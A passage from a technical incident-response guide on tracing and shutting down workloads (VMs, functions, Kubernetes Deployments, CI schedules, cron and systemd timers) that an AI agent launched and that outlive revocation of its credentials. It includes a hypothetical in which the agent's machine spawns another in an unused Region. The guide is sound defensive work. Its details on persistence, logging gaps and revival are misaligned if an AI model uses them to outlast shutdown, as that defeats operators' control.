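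Anyone who can create a pod in a Kubernetes namespace, or add a workflow file to the trusted branch, can use an identity that an administrator set up for something else. An administrator can set a stricter condition for workflows. GitHub lets teams write jobs as reusable workflows that other workflows call, and the administrator can require the token to include the name of a particular one. The cloud would then refuse a job in a new file that doesn't call the approved workflow.

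Deleting the repository stops its jobs but leaves the trust condition in the cloud account. Until recently, that condition could later match another owner's jobs if they took over the abandoned organization or repository name, because their workflows would produce the same subject. GitHub (2026) changed this for repositories created, renamed or transferred after July 15, 2026, by adding permanent ID numbers for the owner and the repository to their subjects. Other repositories keep the old format unless someone opts in, so an operator cleaning up after an agent in an older repository should also remove the condition in the cloud.

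If the operator cancels a GitHub Actions job halfway through, its GITHUB_TOKEN stops working, but any temporary cloud credentials the job has already obtained can remain valid until they expire.

### Schedules that depend on a person

GitHub runs a scheduled workflow only if the user account associated with it, again called the actor, is neither suspended nor deleted. If a company removes an employee from its GitHub organization but the account remains active, the employee's scheduled workflows continue. If the company manages its employees' GitHub accounts centrally, removing someone from its identity system suspends their account and stops their scheduled workflows.

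If an agent has its own GitHub account, its scheduled workflows keep running after an operator revokes its token or removes the account from the organization. Suspending or deleting the account stops them. This is harder to do when the agent works through a developer's account, since few operators would suspend a colleague's account to end a nightly job.

Even suspending the account doesn't reliably stop the schedule, because the actor can change. Someone who changes the repository's default branch becomes the actor for the scheduled workflows on it. Anyone with write access can restart a deactivated schedule, and become its actor, by committing a change to its timing, but other edits to the file don't have that effect. A developer who moves a dormant job from 02:00 to 03:00 may therefore restart the agent's workflow under their own active account without meaning to.

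GitHub sends notifications about scheduled runs to whoever last changed the schedule. In the nightly workflow example, that is the agent's account, so a message about a failed run may go to a mailbox nobody reads.

GitLab, another platform for hosting code and running CI, ties schedules to people more closely. A GitLab schedule is a project setting rather than a line in a file, and whoever creates it becomes its owner. Each scheduled pipeline (a set of CI jobs) runs with the owner's permissions, according to GitLab's *Scheduled pipelines*. According to GitLab's *CI/CD job token*, each job's token likewise has the access level of the user who triggered the pipeline, but it reaches fewer resources than that user's personal token and works only while the job is running.

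Blocking the owner of a GitLab pipeline schedule, or removing them from the project, can make the schedule inactive. Under GitLab's feature rollout plan, *ROLLOUT notify_pipeline_schedule_owner_unavailable*, the schedule's next run should fail, and GitLab should then deactivate the schedule and email the project's maintainers. A maintainer who takes ownership to clear the error reactivates the schedule under their own permissions, so an agent's schedule could restart with more access than the agent had.

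GitLab sometimes deactivates pipeline schedules that should stay active. The GitLab bug report *Scheduled pipelines become inactive when a user is removed* describes schedules that stopped after their owner lost membership of a parent group, even though the owner was still a direct member of the project. This error is a safe one for an operator trying to stop an agent, but it means an inactive schedule is poor evidence that its owner has lost access to the project.

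If the agent's nightly job had been on GitLab, and the operator had revoked the agent's access token at 14:20 and done nothing else, the job would still have run that night. GitLab checks the owner's account and its permissions, and revoking the token changes neither.

### Cron jobs and locked accounts

A cron job runs under a Unix user ID rather than a cloud identity. The cron daemon, a background program that starts with the server, runs as root (the Unix administrator account). When a command is due, the daemon starts a process and switches it to the user ID of the cron table's owner, without the owner logging in. Changing the owner's password or removing the owner's SSH keys, which are used for remote login, therefore doesn't affect the job. Revoking the agent's cloud token doesn't affect it either, unless the command uses a copy of that token.

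Locking the account often doesn't stop cron jobs either. The usual Linux command changes the stored password so that nothing typed can match it, which blocks password logins and little else. Administrators sometimes also replace the account's shell, the program that starts at login, with one that refuses logins. This doesn't stop cron jobs because cron normally runs its commands with a standard shell of its own.

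Setting the account's expiry date in the past is more effective. Most Linux distributions connect cron to PAM, a framework that programs use to check whether an account may be used. Cron then runs this check before each job and doesn't start the job if the account has expired. A password past its maximum age can also block the job, so a new password policy can silently stop a company's backups. Servers whose cron doesn't use PAM skip these checks.

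If someone deletes the account, cron ignores its table because it can no longer match the table to a user. The table may remain on disk, since not every tool that deletes accounts also deletes their cron tables. If an administrator later creates an account with the same name, the agent's job could start running again. Deleting the account also doesn't stop a command that has already started, because a running process keeps its numeric user ID even after the account is gone.

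### Timers under systemd

Most current Linux systems also have systemd, a program that starts and supervises services and can run them on schedules called timers. A timer is a file that sets when to run, paired with a service file that sets what to run. Creating a system-wide timer takes administrator rights, but systemd doesn't check afterwards who created it. The service runs as root unless its file specifies another user, so there may be no personal account to lock or delete.

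Where the file does name a user, systemd, unlike cron, runs a system service without a PAM check unless the file enables one. An expired account's cron jobs can therefore stop while its timers keep running on the same server. Deleting the account does stop future runs, because systemd can't start a service for a user that doesn't exist.

Systemd timers have an optional setting that runs a job soon after the server starts if it was missed while the server was off. Standard cron waits for the next scheduled time instead. Switching off the server overnight might therefore keep the agent's cron job from running, but a timer with that setting would run the job when the server starts in the morning.

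Ordinary users can create their own timers without administrator rights. These run under a separate copy of systemd that starts when the user logs in and normally stops when the user's last session ends. If the agent had created such a timer over SSH, ending its session could well have ended the timer too. Schedules rarely stop with their launcher by default like this. The timer would have kept running if someone had enabled "lingering" for the user, which keeps the user's copy of systemd running from startup whether or not anyone logs in.

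### The five kinds of workload compared

The agent's own permissions mattered only once for each workload in the example, at the check in the second column. The third column lists what the platform checks each time it starts the workload or renews its credentials. The last column lists the events that end the workload's authority. After some of these events, credentials already issued remain valid until they expire.

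| Workload | Checked at launch | Checked at each run or renewal | What ends the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | The launcher may create machines and attach this role | The machine exists and still has the role | Someone terminates the machine, detaches the role or removes the role's permissions |
| Function | The launcher may create functions and attach this role | The trigger may invoke the function, and the function service may assume the role | Someone deletes the function or removes the role's permissions; removing the trigger stops only the runs it starts |
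| Pods in a Deployment | The launcher may create Deployments in the namespace | For a new pod, the controller may create it and the service account exists; for a new token, the pod and the account exist | Someone deletes the Deployment and its pods, or the service account; outside services may accept a token until it expires |
| Scheduled CI workflow | On GitHub, the launcher can get the file onto the default branch; on GitLab, the launcher may create schedules in the project | On GitHub, the actor's account is active; on GitLab, the owner still has the necessary access; for cloud access, the job's details match the trust condition | Someone disables or deletes the schedule, suspends the actor (GitHub) or blocks or removes the owner (GitLab); removing the trust condition ends only new cloud access |
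| Cron job | The launcher may edit the user's table | The user exists and, where cron uses PAM, the account has not expired | Someone deletes the line or the account, or sets the account to expire where cron uses PAM |

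## How can everything the agent launched be found?

An operator can trace the agent's workloads through the audit log, the platform's record of who made which management call and when. The operator can also take an inventory of everything that exists now and rule out whatever the organization can account for. The operator needs both because the log may omit some workloads and the inventory won't reveal any that pass for legitimate work.

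A trace through the logs and an inventory of what exists now can each find workloads that the other misses. If the agent changed the code of a function that another team wrote two years ago, an inventory would not flag the function, because it is on the list of legitimate workloads, but the audit log would contain the change. A trace can also find a machine that launched another machine and then deleted itself, which an inventory would not include. If the agent added a line to a cron table on a server that doesn't log such edits, a trace would miss the line, but an inventory that lists the server's cron tables would include it.

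### Tracing from the launching credential

During a trace, the operator treats every workload that turns up as a possible launcher:

1. Start a list with the launching credential and any other credentials the agent held.
2. Take an item from the list and search every relevant audit log for successful calls it made that created or changed a workload, a trigger or a credential.
3. For each workload that turns up, look up the identity it runs under.
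4. Add each new workload (with its identity) and each new credential to the list.
5. Repeat from step 2 until nothing on the list remains to be searched.

The search produces a list of the agent's descendants, which are the workloads it started, the workloads those started, and so on. It may never finish if workloads are still launching others, so the operator should normally block new workloads from starting (a launch freeze) before beginning the search.

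The search covers credentials because an agent can use one to get another. On AWS, it can use its launching credential to assume a role, then launch a machine with the temporary credentials it receives. Those credentials have their own access key ID, so a search for the original key would find the request to assume the role but not the launch.

In the 14:00 example, suppose the machine's instance role allows it to launch other machines. At 14:40, twenty minutes after the operator revoked the launching credential, software on the machine launches a second machine with the same role in an AWS Region (a geographic group of data centers) that the company has never used. The operator begins the trace at 15:30.

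| Round | Starting point | Logs to search | What turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Launching credential | Cloud, Kubernetes and GitHub audit logs, and the server's own logs | Virtual machine, function, Deployment, CI workflow, cron job |
| 2 | Virtual machine | Cloud audit log in every Region | Second virtual machine |
| 2 | Function | Cloud audit log in every Region | Nothing |
| 2 | Deployment's pods | Kubernetes audit log, and the cloud's if the pods have cloud access | Nothing |
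| 2 | CI workflow | GitHub's logs, and the cloud's if the job has cloud access | Nothing, because it has not run |
| 2 | Cron job | The server's logs, and those of any service the user has keys for | Nothing |
| 3 | Second virtual machine | Cloud audit log in every Region | Nothing |

An operator who searched only for the launching credential would have found only five workloads. The first machine made the request for the sixth under its instance role, so the credential doesn't appear in that log entry.

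The result for the CI workflow is valid only until the workflow runs tonight. Its job may launch something, so the operator would have to search again afterward. Reading the workflow file at 15:30 is quicker and also shows what the job will do.

The operator can find the first machine's calls by searching the log for its instance ID, which is the session name an EC2 machine has when it calls AWS. Searching by access key ID is less reliable, because each new set of temporary credentials has a different one. In the earlier timeline, the machine moved to its second set of credentials at around 20:00, so a search for the first key would miss everything it did after that.

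Some operators also have a record of the agent's own tool calls. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends that environments for testing AI systems keep records that the agents can't alter, covering the work each agent starts, delegates or schedules and the permissions used. Such a record is a good check on the first round, but it may not help with the second, because software on the virtual machine, rather than the agent, launched the other machine.

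### Listing everything and subtracting what is legitimate

An inventory should begin with a list of the places where workloads can exist: cloud accounts, clusters, namespaces, repositories and servers. The operator should get this list from the organization's central records, not from the agent's team, because some of the places may be new. An agent with enough permissions can create a repository or a namespace. AWS's *What do I do if I notice unauthorized activity* also tells customers to look for fraudulent accounts linked to their organization.

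That article also tells them to check every AWS Region, including those where they never launched anything. It draws particular attention to these resource types:

- EC2 virtual machines, including stopped ones and discounted Spot Instances, and the machine images used to start them
- Auto Scaling groups, which are controllers that keep a chosen number of machines running
- storage volumes and snapshots
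- clusters in ECS, AWS's container service, and repositories of container images
- Lambda functions and layers, which are packages of code that functions share
- Lightsail instances, a simpler kind of virtual machine
- Route 53 internet domains
- SageMaker notebook instances, which are machines for data analysis

AWS's *What can I do if I notice unauthorized activity*, which appears to be a newer version, no longer includes the list but still tells customers to check every Region. The list remains useful, but it omits schedules, which is a serious gap for this purpose. An operator who followed it exactly would find the function in the example but not the trigger that runs it every five minutes. On AWS, the operator should also list EventBridge rules and schedules, which start work at set times or in response to events, and Lambda's event source mappings.

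A company that checks 10 resource types in 15 Regions across 20 accounts needs 10 × 15 × 20 = 3,000 listings, which calls for a script or an organization-wide inventory service.

The operator then rules out the legitimate workloads. The best evidence is usually an inventory from before 14:00, or the configuration files from which the company builds its systems. If the agent had access to those files, the operator should use the version from before 14:00, because the agent may have added its own workloads to the current one. Someone has to confirm that they own and still need each remaining workload.

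Names are weak evidence of who launched a machine, because an agent working in a company's repository will often follow the company's naming conventions, as its instructions may require. A machine called `nightly-build-07` could be the agent's or someone else's. Creation times are better evidence. If the agent started at 14:00, it can't have launched a machine that existed before then, though it may have changed it. Creation times help less where controllers replace machines all day. There, the operator can check who created each Auto Scaling group and then account for its machines together.

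AWS also suggests comparing the current month's usage with the previous month's. This should reveal the second virtual machine, because the company has no other costs in that machine's Region. It would probably not reveal the function, which uses very little computing.

If something is still unexplained, the operator can trace it back to what launched it. AWS tells customers investigating an unexpected machine to search the log for its instance ID, open the entry for the RunInstances request that created it, and copy the access key ID. Searching for that key then shows the other calls made with it. These instructions cover only long-term keys. In the example, the second machine's RunInstances entry would instead point to the first machine's session, and the first machine's entry would point to the agent.

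### Where to look on each platform

For each platform, the table gives the log that records launches, the field that identifies the launcher, and a listing that includes workloads regardless of who created them.

| Platform | Log | Field that identifies the launcher | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | CloudTrail | `userIdentity`, which includes the access key ID and session name | Each service's listing in every Region, or AWS Config where it is already recording |
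| Google Cloud | Admin Activity audit log | `principalEmail`, or `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` for impersonation | Cloud Asset Inventory, for the whole organization |
| Azure | Activity log | `caller`, plus the IDs under `claims` | Azure Resource Graph, for every subscription |
| Kubernetes | API server audit log, if someone has configured it | `user.username` | Deployments, StatefulSets, DaemonSets, Jobs, CronJobs and pods in all namespaces |
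| GitHub | Organization audit log and workflow run history | `actor` | Workflow files in every repository |
| Linux host | Linux audit log, if it has a rule for the relevant files; otherwise cron and systemd logs | `auid`, the user who originally logged in | Every user's cron table, the system-wide tables, systemd timers and the `at` queue of one-time jobs |

AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes several fields that help trace a request. When a service such as Auto Scaling makes a request, `invokedBy` contains the service's name, so the operator has to find out who created the Auto Scaling group. For requests from services such as Lambda, `inScopeOf` can identify the resource that received the credentials, so the operator can distinguish two functions that share a role.

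Another field, `sourceIdentity`, identifies the original user even after one role has assumed another, if an administrator has set it up. But it won't connect the agent to what its virtual machine does, because EC2, rather than the agent, obtains the machine's credentials.

The Google Cloud log entry for a new virtual machine contains both the creator's email address and the machine's service account, according to Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts*. From that one entry, an operator can therefore learn who launched the machine and which identity to search for next.

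An agent may also impersonate a service account by creating a short-lived token for it. `principalEmail` then contains the service account's address, so a search of that field for the agent's own address misses these calls. Google Cloud recommends a second search, for entries where `protoPayload.authenticationInfo.serviceAccountDelegationInfo.firstPartyPrincipal.principalEmail` matches the compromised identity. This search doesn't find calls from a machine the agent launched, because the machine gets its tokens from the metadata service.

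Google Cloud also advises checking for service account keys, user accounts and project-level SSH keys created during the incident. Although these are not workloads, each could give someone a way back in, and a new key belongs on the trace's list. Log entries for calls authenticated with a service account key generally include the key's full name, so the operator can find what the agent did with that key.

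According to Microsoft's *Azure Activity Log event schema*, the `caller` field contains a user's email address or the name of a user or application. The `claims` field contains details from the token that authenticated the request, including application and object IDs. The log has separate entries for the start and outcome of each write operation, so an operator should count resources, not entries. Entries from one larger operation share a `correlationId`, which helps an operator link them when a single deployment creates a machine along with its disk and network.

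**Kubernetes.** Ordinary Kubernetes objects such as Deployments and pods have no field for the user who created them. Their `managedFields` entries contain only the name of the client program, such as `kubectl`, which many people may use. Only the audit log connects a Deployment to the agent. To trace an unexplained pod, the operator should follow its owner references up to the Deployment, then search the log for the request that created the Deployment.

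The Kubernetes API server writes no audit log unless an administrator has given it a policy that specifies what to record. Some managed services, including Amazon's, also leave the log off by default. Kubernetes has other records called events, which people sometimes mistake for an audit log, but they disappear after an hour by default and don't identify users.

Despite its name, the command `kubectl get all` omits most custom resources, which are object types that an add-on defines. If a cluster has an add-on for scheduling, the agent could have created a schedule that this command doesn't list, so the operator needs to list the custom types separately.

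The author's name on a GitHub commit is weak evidence of who made it, because whoever makes the commit can set the name to anything. The `actor` field in GitHub's audit log shows the account that GitHub authenticated. If the agent works through a developer's account, both fields will probably contain the developer's name. In that case, organizations on GitHub's enterprise plan can separate the agent's actions from the developer's by searching the log for a hash of the agent's access token.

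The operator should also check branches other than the default one, because a workflow that starts when someone pushes code can run from the branch they push to.

**Linux hosts.** The Linux audit system can record edits to cron tables, but only if an administrator has added a rule. Its `auid` field keeps the ID of the user who logged in, even if that user switches to another account. Without a rule, the operator has the standard cron log, where the `crontab` command usually records who replaced whose table. A program that writes directly to the system-wide tables leaves no such record. An inventory matters most on servers without an audit rule, and listing the schedules on one takes only a few minutes.

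### How long the logs last and how late they arrive

A function can easily outlast the log entry for its creation. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* says that the built-in history covers the past 90 days. After 90 days, the function in the example will have run 25,920 times, and the history will no longer contain the request that created it. To keep entries longer, a customer has to set up separate storage, such as a "trail" that saves them as files.

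Azure also keeps its activity log for 90 days. According to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, Azure stores a resource's creator only in this log. Customers who export the log can keep it for up to 12 years. The same value can be capitalized differently across exported entries, so the operator should ignore case when searching them.

Google Cloud keeps administrative log entries for a fixed 400 days, according to its *Logging quotas and usage limits*. It keeps most other entries for 30 days by default. GitHub keeps an organization's audit log for 180 days but keeps Git events, such as pushes, for only seven. An operator who investigates a workflow file two weeks after it was pushed may therefore have to rely on the commit history. Kubernetes and Linux logs last as long as the administrator's storage settings allow, which on a busy server may be only a few days.

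Very recent launches can be missing too. CloudTrail delivers entries about five minutes after a call on average, but AWS doesn't guarantee that time. On Azure, entries are usually available within 3 to 20 minutes. If the agent had launched its 14:05 machine on Azure, the entry might not have appeared until 14:25, so a search at 14:21 could have missed it. The operator should search again after at least the usual delay, and it's worth listing the machines in the meantime.

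### Calls that the logs omit by default

Cloud logs mainly record management calls, such as creating a machine, and usually omit calls that read or use existing resources. AWS CloudTrail logs management events by default, but customers have to turn on logging for data events, which include Lambda function invocations. Without that logging, the operator can see in CloudTrail that the agent created a function but can't count the function's runs. Azure's activity log typically omits read operations. These omissions matter little for listing launches, but they make it harder to learn what each workload did.

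With Google Cloud's default settings, the operator can't see which short-lived service account tokens the agent created. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* explains that Admin Activity logs, which cover the creation of machines, are always on. Data Access logs are off by default for every service except BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, and creating a short-lived token produces only a Data Access entry. If the agent used a token to launch something, the launch normally appears with the agent's address in the delegation field, but an unused token leaves no entry.

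An operator may also have trouble proving which CI job launched a machine if the job exchanged its GitHub token for access to Google Cloud and Data Access logs were not enabled. Google Cloud's *Example logs for Workload Identity Federation* says that customers must enable these logs to record every step of the exchange.

AWS does not log `iam:PassRole` as a separate event, so the operator has to look for a role in each request that created or changed a resource. On Google Cloud, one search for `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` can list the accounts the agent attached in a project.

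### Searches that return too little

An empty result can mean that there was nothing to find or that the search was incomplete. CloudTrail's event history covers one account and one Region at a time, and each search can filter on only one attribute besides time. In the example company, which has 20 accounts and 15 Regions, each starting point requires 300 searches. Four of the starting points involve AWS (the launching credential, the two machines and the function), so covering them takes 1,200 searches.

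A trail that collects entries from every account and Region in one place avoids this. AWS's CloudTrail Lake can also search across accounts and Regions, but *CloudTrail Lake availability change*, from AWS, says it closed to new customers on May 31, 2026. AWS directs them to CloudWatch, its monitoring service. Older incident response guides may still recommend CloudTrail Lake.

The operator's search should include the US East (N. Virginia) Region, even if the company runs nothing there. AWS records events from IAM, its permissions system, only in that Region. If the agent created a user or access key while working in Frankfurt, a search of the Frankfurt records wouldn't find it.

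Google Cloud's command-line tool reads only the past day's log entries unless the user specifies a longer period, so an operator who ran it with the default setting at 15:00 the next day would miss all five launches. The operator may also lack permission to see some entries. The Logs Viewer role gives access to Admin Activity entries but not to Data Access entries in the default storage. Seeing both requires the Private Logs Viewer role.

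### Shared identities

When AWS virtual machines share a role, their session names tell them apart in the log. On Google Cloud, the caller's network address can help distinguish machines that share a service account, although Google Cloud sometimes redacts the address if the machine has no external one. In Kubernetes, audit entries for calls made with a pod's bound token can include the pod's name. Azure machines that share a user-assigned identity are harder to tell apart.

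The launching credential may be shared as well. If the agent used a developer's role, searching for that role also returns launches by the developer and perhaps by other agents. On AWS, the access key ID identifies the session, but AWS says the ID may be blank or absent for security reasons. AWS also marks requests made through its Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which can help unless the agent called AWS directly. Google Cloud's MCP servers write Data Access logs, but only if someone enabled those logs beforehand.

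The operator will still be unsure whether the agent launched some workloads. The operator can ask the developer about a handful of machines, but probably not about four hundred. Lu points out that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks. Requiring every launch to carry a tag identifying the agent would remove much of this uncertainty, provided the tags are in place before the incident.

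### Stopped machines and waiting triggers

A list of running machines omits stopped ones. If the agent had stopped its virtual machine at 14:18 to save money, such a list at 14:21 would not have included it. A stopped EC2 machine keeps its role and normally its main disk, and a schedule or anyone with the right permission can start it again. Any cron jobs on it then resume.

Triggers need their own list because the workloads they start may not be running for most of the day. They include Cloud Scheduler jobs and Pub/Sub subscriptions on Google Cloud, and CronJobs in Kubernetes. The operator should record what each trigger starts and under which identity, then add that workload to the trace, even if it belongs to another team. If an agent creates a new schedule for an old, legitimate function, the schedule is the only new item in the inventory.

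GitHub's run history doesn't include workflows that have never run, so the operator has to open each workflow file and read the list of events that start it.

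## How are the workloads stopped, and in what order?

An operator should first stop whatever can start new work, then cut off the access of the workloads already running, and only then shut them down. The machines and pods cost money and do the damage, but some of them will come back if the operator shuts them down first, and shutting them down can destroy the evidence of what they did.

The full order has seven steps:

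1. Block new launches (the launch freeze), so that the list of workloads stops growing.
2. Disable the triggers, which would otherwise start workloads again.
3. Pause or remove the controllers, which would replace whatever the operator shuts down.
4. Cut off the workload identities, so that neither the workloads nor anyone with a copy of their credentials can use other cloud services.
5. Isolate the workloads from the network, because a machine with no cloud permissions can still reach the internet.
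6. Preserve evidence, such as disks and logs, while it still exists.
7. Terminate the workloads.

The platforms don't enforce this order, and sometimes it's right to break it. If the function in the 14:00 example is deleting customer records every five minutes, the operator should cut off its role first and freeze launches afterward. Two people can also do steps 4 and 5 at the same time.

### Freezing launches

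Revoking the launching credential at 14:20 stopped the agent from launching workloads, but the workloads already running could still launch others. At 14:40, the first virtual machine used its own instance role to launch a second one. A launch freeze therefore has to cover every identity that might launch something, and at this stage the operator doesn't know which identities can.

On AWS, an administrator can impose a freeze with a service control policy (SCP). According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, an SCP limits what users and roles in an organization's member accounts can do, whatever permissions those accounts have granted them. The policy would deny requests to create or start machines, create or change functions and schedules, or attach roles. If it had been in force by 14:40, AWS would have refused the first machine's request, even though it was for a Region the company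 had never used. The policy needs an exception for the people handling the incident, who may have to start a machine to examine a copied disk.

AWS strongly recommends testing an SCP thoroughly before attaching it to a whole organization, because a mistake can lock people out of services they need. There is no time for such testing during an incident, so operators should write and test the freeze policy beforehand. NDX:Try's *Service Control Policies* (2026) describes an organization that has a pool of AWS accounts and uses SCPs to keep the quarantined ones fully write-protected. With a quarantine group like that ready, an operator could freeze an account by moving it into the group.

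SCPs don't affect the management account, which administers the organization, so the freeze wouldn't stop an agent working there. They also don't affect identities from outside the organization, even those that have access to one of the company's storage buckets, or service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf.

The gap for service-linked roles is the easiest to overlook. According to AWS's *Service-linked roles for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*, Auto Scaling uses such a role to create machines and to pass instance roles to them. So it seems that an existing Auto Scaling group can keep launching machines during an SCP freeze, though AWS doesn't say this explicitly. This helps the company's legitimate groups, which can still replace failed machines, but the agent's groups can do the same, so the operator has to deal with those groups separately.

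AWS has two other kinds of organization-wide policy, and each covers part of what SCPs miss. Resource control policies limit access to the resources themselves, including access by outsiders. *Resource control policies (RCPs)* says they work only for a listed set of services and, like SCPs, exempt service-linked roles and the management account. Declarative policies do apply to service-linked roles, because each AWS service enforces the setting itself. *Declarative policies* describes one that restricts which machine images an account can use and another that blocks internet access for virtual networks. An operator could probably use the image restriction to stop an Auto Scaling group from launching anything. But AWS presents these policies as a way to maintain a standard configuration, not as an emergency control, and the restriction would affect every other group that uses the same images.

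In Kubernetes, an administrator can take the simpler step of setting a quota of zero pods on a namespace. The API server then rejects every new pod there, including those that controllers request, but existing pods keep running. On GitHub, an organization's owner can turn off Actions for one repository or for all of them, which also stops everyone else's builds.

### Disabling triggers

It's usually better to disable a trigger than to delete it. A disabled schedule starts nothing, but it still contains the workload's name, the timing and the identity involved, all of which an investigator may want.

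The operator can disable triggers in the order they are due. In the example, the function runs every five minutes and the CI workflow isn't due until tonight, so if the operator has time to disable only one trigger, it should be the function's schedule.

An operator who isn't sure what can start an AWS function can set its reserved concurrency, the number of runs allowed at once, to zero. This blocks new runs from every trigger, including any the operator hasn't found, but a run already in progress continues until it finishes or reaches its time limit. Similarly, suspending a Kubernetes CronJob doesn't stop jobs it has already started.

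The cron job takes more care because other teams use the same server, and stopping the cron daemon would also stop their backups and reports. The operator should save a copy of the agent's crontab, comment out the agent's line, and check whether the command is currently running.

### Deleting the pods before their Deployment

Suppose the operator skips ahead and, at 15:46, deletes the three pods in the agent's Deployment. The Deployment still specifies three pods, so the ReplicaSet controller requests three more. A minute later, three pods are running again under the same service account, with new tokens.

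The operator has also lost any files that existed only inside the original pods, and may have lost their logs if the cluster doesn't send them elsewhere. The new pods were created at 15:46, almost an hour and a half after the operator revoked the agent's credential, so someone who didn't know about the Deployment might conclude that the agent was still launching pods.

Deleting the Deployment first avoids this, because that normally deletes its pods too. An operator who wants to keep one pod to examine can first change the label that connects it to the ReplicaSet. The controller will start a replacement, but the original pod will no longer belong to the Deployment, so deleting the Deployment won't remove it.

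A quota of zero would have prevented the replacements at 15:46, but the Deployment would still specify three pods, and Kubernetes would create them once someone lifted the quota. Another controller can also recreate the Deployment itself after the operator deletes it. Some companies use a tool that makes a cluster match files in a repository, so if the agent added its Deployment to those files, the operator has to remove it from them before deleting it from the cluster.

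Auto Scaling groups on AWS behave much the same way, and the operator can pause them. AWS's *How suspended processes affect other processes* explains that a group with its Launch process suspended can't start machines, even for scheduled or automatic increases in size, but still terminates machines that fail their health checks. When someone resumes Launch, the group immediately replaces the machines it terminated during the suspension.

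An operator who wants to preserve evidence should suspend Terminate as well as Launch. Cutting off a machine's role or network could easily make it fail a health check, and the group might then delete the machine the operator meant to examine. With both processes suspended, the operator can still detach machines from the group, but should reduce the group's desired size at the same time. Otherwise, the group will try to replace the detached machines once Launch resumes.

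The operator also stops controllers before revoking an identity's access because a replacement workload starts with new credentials. If the operator revokes a role's existing sessions while an Auto Scaling group is still active, the affected machines may fail and the group may replace them. The revocation doesn't apply to the replacements because their sessions begin after it.

### Cutting off access and ending compute

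A machine keeps running after its role is denied every permission. The customer keeps paying for it, and it can still connect to the internet. It could send out data it has already read, or use a password stored on its disk to log in to an outside service.

Terminating the machine stops its computing, but copies of its credentials may still work. In the example, the first machine's original credentials are valid until 20:05. If the operator terminates the machine at 16:00 and does nothing about its role, anyone with a copy can use them for another four hours and five minutes.

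Denying the role's permissions also works against copied credentials, wherever they are. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, AWS evaluates the permissions each time someone uses the credentials. The credentials remain valid, but every request made with them fails. The change may take a few minutes to reach all of AWS, so calls may not stop as soon as the operator saves the policy.

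### Revoking an AWS role's sessions

The "Revoke active sessions" button in AWS's console cuts off existing sessions but doesn't affect later ones. It is therefore not enough for a running machine, which will get a new session.

According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, when an operator revokes a role's sessions, AWS attaches a policy to the role that denies all actions to sessions issued before a cutoff time. The cutoff is about 30 seconds after the operator revokes the sessions, to catch any that begin while the policy is still spreading through AWS's systems. Sessions that begin after the cutoff are unaffected. Operators can't use this method on service-linked roles.

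A person whose session has been revoked can sign in again, but a virtual machine depends on its metadata service for new credentials. In *Containing Compromised EC2 Credentials Without (Hopefully) Breaking Things*, Mogull (2023) found that this service keeps supplying the revoked credentials until they expire, because it is separate from AWS's permissions system. In Mogull's training lab, a small application that tested its credentials by trying to reach a storage bucket kept failing after a revocation.

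The renewal schedule in AWS's current documentation is consistent with that account but doesn't confirm it, because AWS doesn't describe what the metadata service does after a revocation. Mogull's finding is more than three years old, and AWS could have changed the behavior since. An operator who plans to rely on this behavior should test it on a spare machine.

If it still holds, a revocation at 15:50 would have these effects in the example, with the same six-hour credentials as before:

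| Workload | Credentials at 15:50 | When access returns |
|---|---|---|
| First virtual machine | Issued at 14:05, valid until 20:05 | Around 20:00 |
| Second virtual machine | Issued at 14:40, valid until 20:40 | Around 20:35 |
| Function, if the operator also revokes its role's sessions | Issued for a recent run | Possibly at the next run, at 15:55 |

The two machines share a role, so one revocation covers both. At 16:00 the operator would see both machines' calls failing and might reasonably think the job was done. Four hours later, with nobody watching, the first machine would start working again. The function might be back within five minutes, because Lambda can give a new run new credentials. (Lambda sometimes reuses the environment from an earlier run, so it could take longer.)

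Revoking sessions makes more sense when the workload is legitimate and someone has copied its credentials. The copies stop working permanently, and the workload recovers once it has new credentials, though an outage of several hours may be unacceptable. For a workload that shouldn't exist, the operator needs a measure that also applies to its future credentials.

One option is to separate the machine from its role before revoking the sessions. Mogull describes how a colleague in the field removed a role from a machine's instance profile and found that the machine could still use the role's credentials, because the metadata service already had them. Mogull says revoking the sessions would work at that point, because the metadata service can't get new credentials for a role that is no longer in the profile. Other machines that use the same instance profile would also lose the role.

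The other option is a policy that explicitly denies the role every action, with no time condition. It applies to existing and future sessions, so the machine still gets new credentials at 20:00 but can't do anything with them. Deleting the role's existing permissions instead may not be enough, because a storage bucket or other resource can have its own policy that grants the role access. AWS says a role can still use such access unless a policy explicitly denies it.

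Both kinds of denial apply only to the role they are attached to. If the first machine had already used its role to assume a second one, it would also hold credentials for that role, and the operator would have to deny those separately. The trace through the audit log should show whether this happened.

### Cutting off access on Google Cloud and Azure

On Google Cloud, the operator can disable the service account. According to Google Cloud, every workload that uses the account then immediately loses access to the company's resources. The block lasts until someone enables the account again, whereas a session revocation on AWS stops applying to a workload when it requests a new token.

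If the account is re-enabled too soon, a copied token that hasn't expired could start working again. Google Cloud therefore tells customers to wait at least 60 minutes after disabling an account before re-enabling it, or longer if they have allowed longer token lifetimes. If the operator disabled the account at 15:50 and a colleague re-enabled it at 16:10 to restore a broken service, a one-hour token issued at 15:45 could work for another 35 minutes.

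The operator can instead leave the account enabled and apply a deny policy. They can limit the policy to particular projects or folders, and to the most sensitive permissions. It also blocks tokens that are already in use. Creating one requires the Deny Admin role, granted at the organization level, which the person on call may not have.

On Azure, the 24-hour token cache delays some permission changes but not others. Azure writes a managed identity's group and app-role memberships into its tokens, so if the operator removes the identity from a group, Microsoft says, it may keep the group's permissions for several hours. (An app role is a set of permissions that a particular application defines.)

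Permissions assigned directly to the identity don't have this problem. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure RBAC* says that removing a role assignment takes effect within 10 minutes. However, removing a built-in role that covers data access may not affect that access for several hours if the role was assigned at the level of a management group, which is a collection of subscriptions.

If the agent's machine got its access through a group, the operator could instead remove the role assignment from the group itself. This should be faster, since the assignment isn't stored in the token, but every other group member would lose access too. All the shorter times are somewhat uncertain, because Microsoft's *Managed identities in Azure Container Apps* warns more broadly that after a change to a resource's access policy, an app may keep receiving a cached token with outdated permissions until that token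 expires.

The table compares the main methods.

| Method | How soon it works | Does it apply to credentials issued later? |
|---|---|---|
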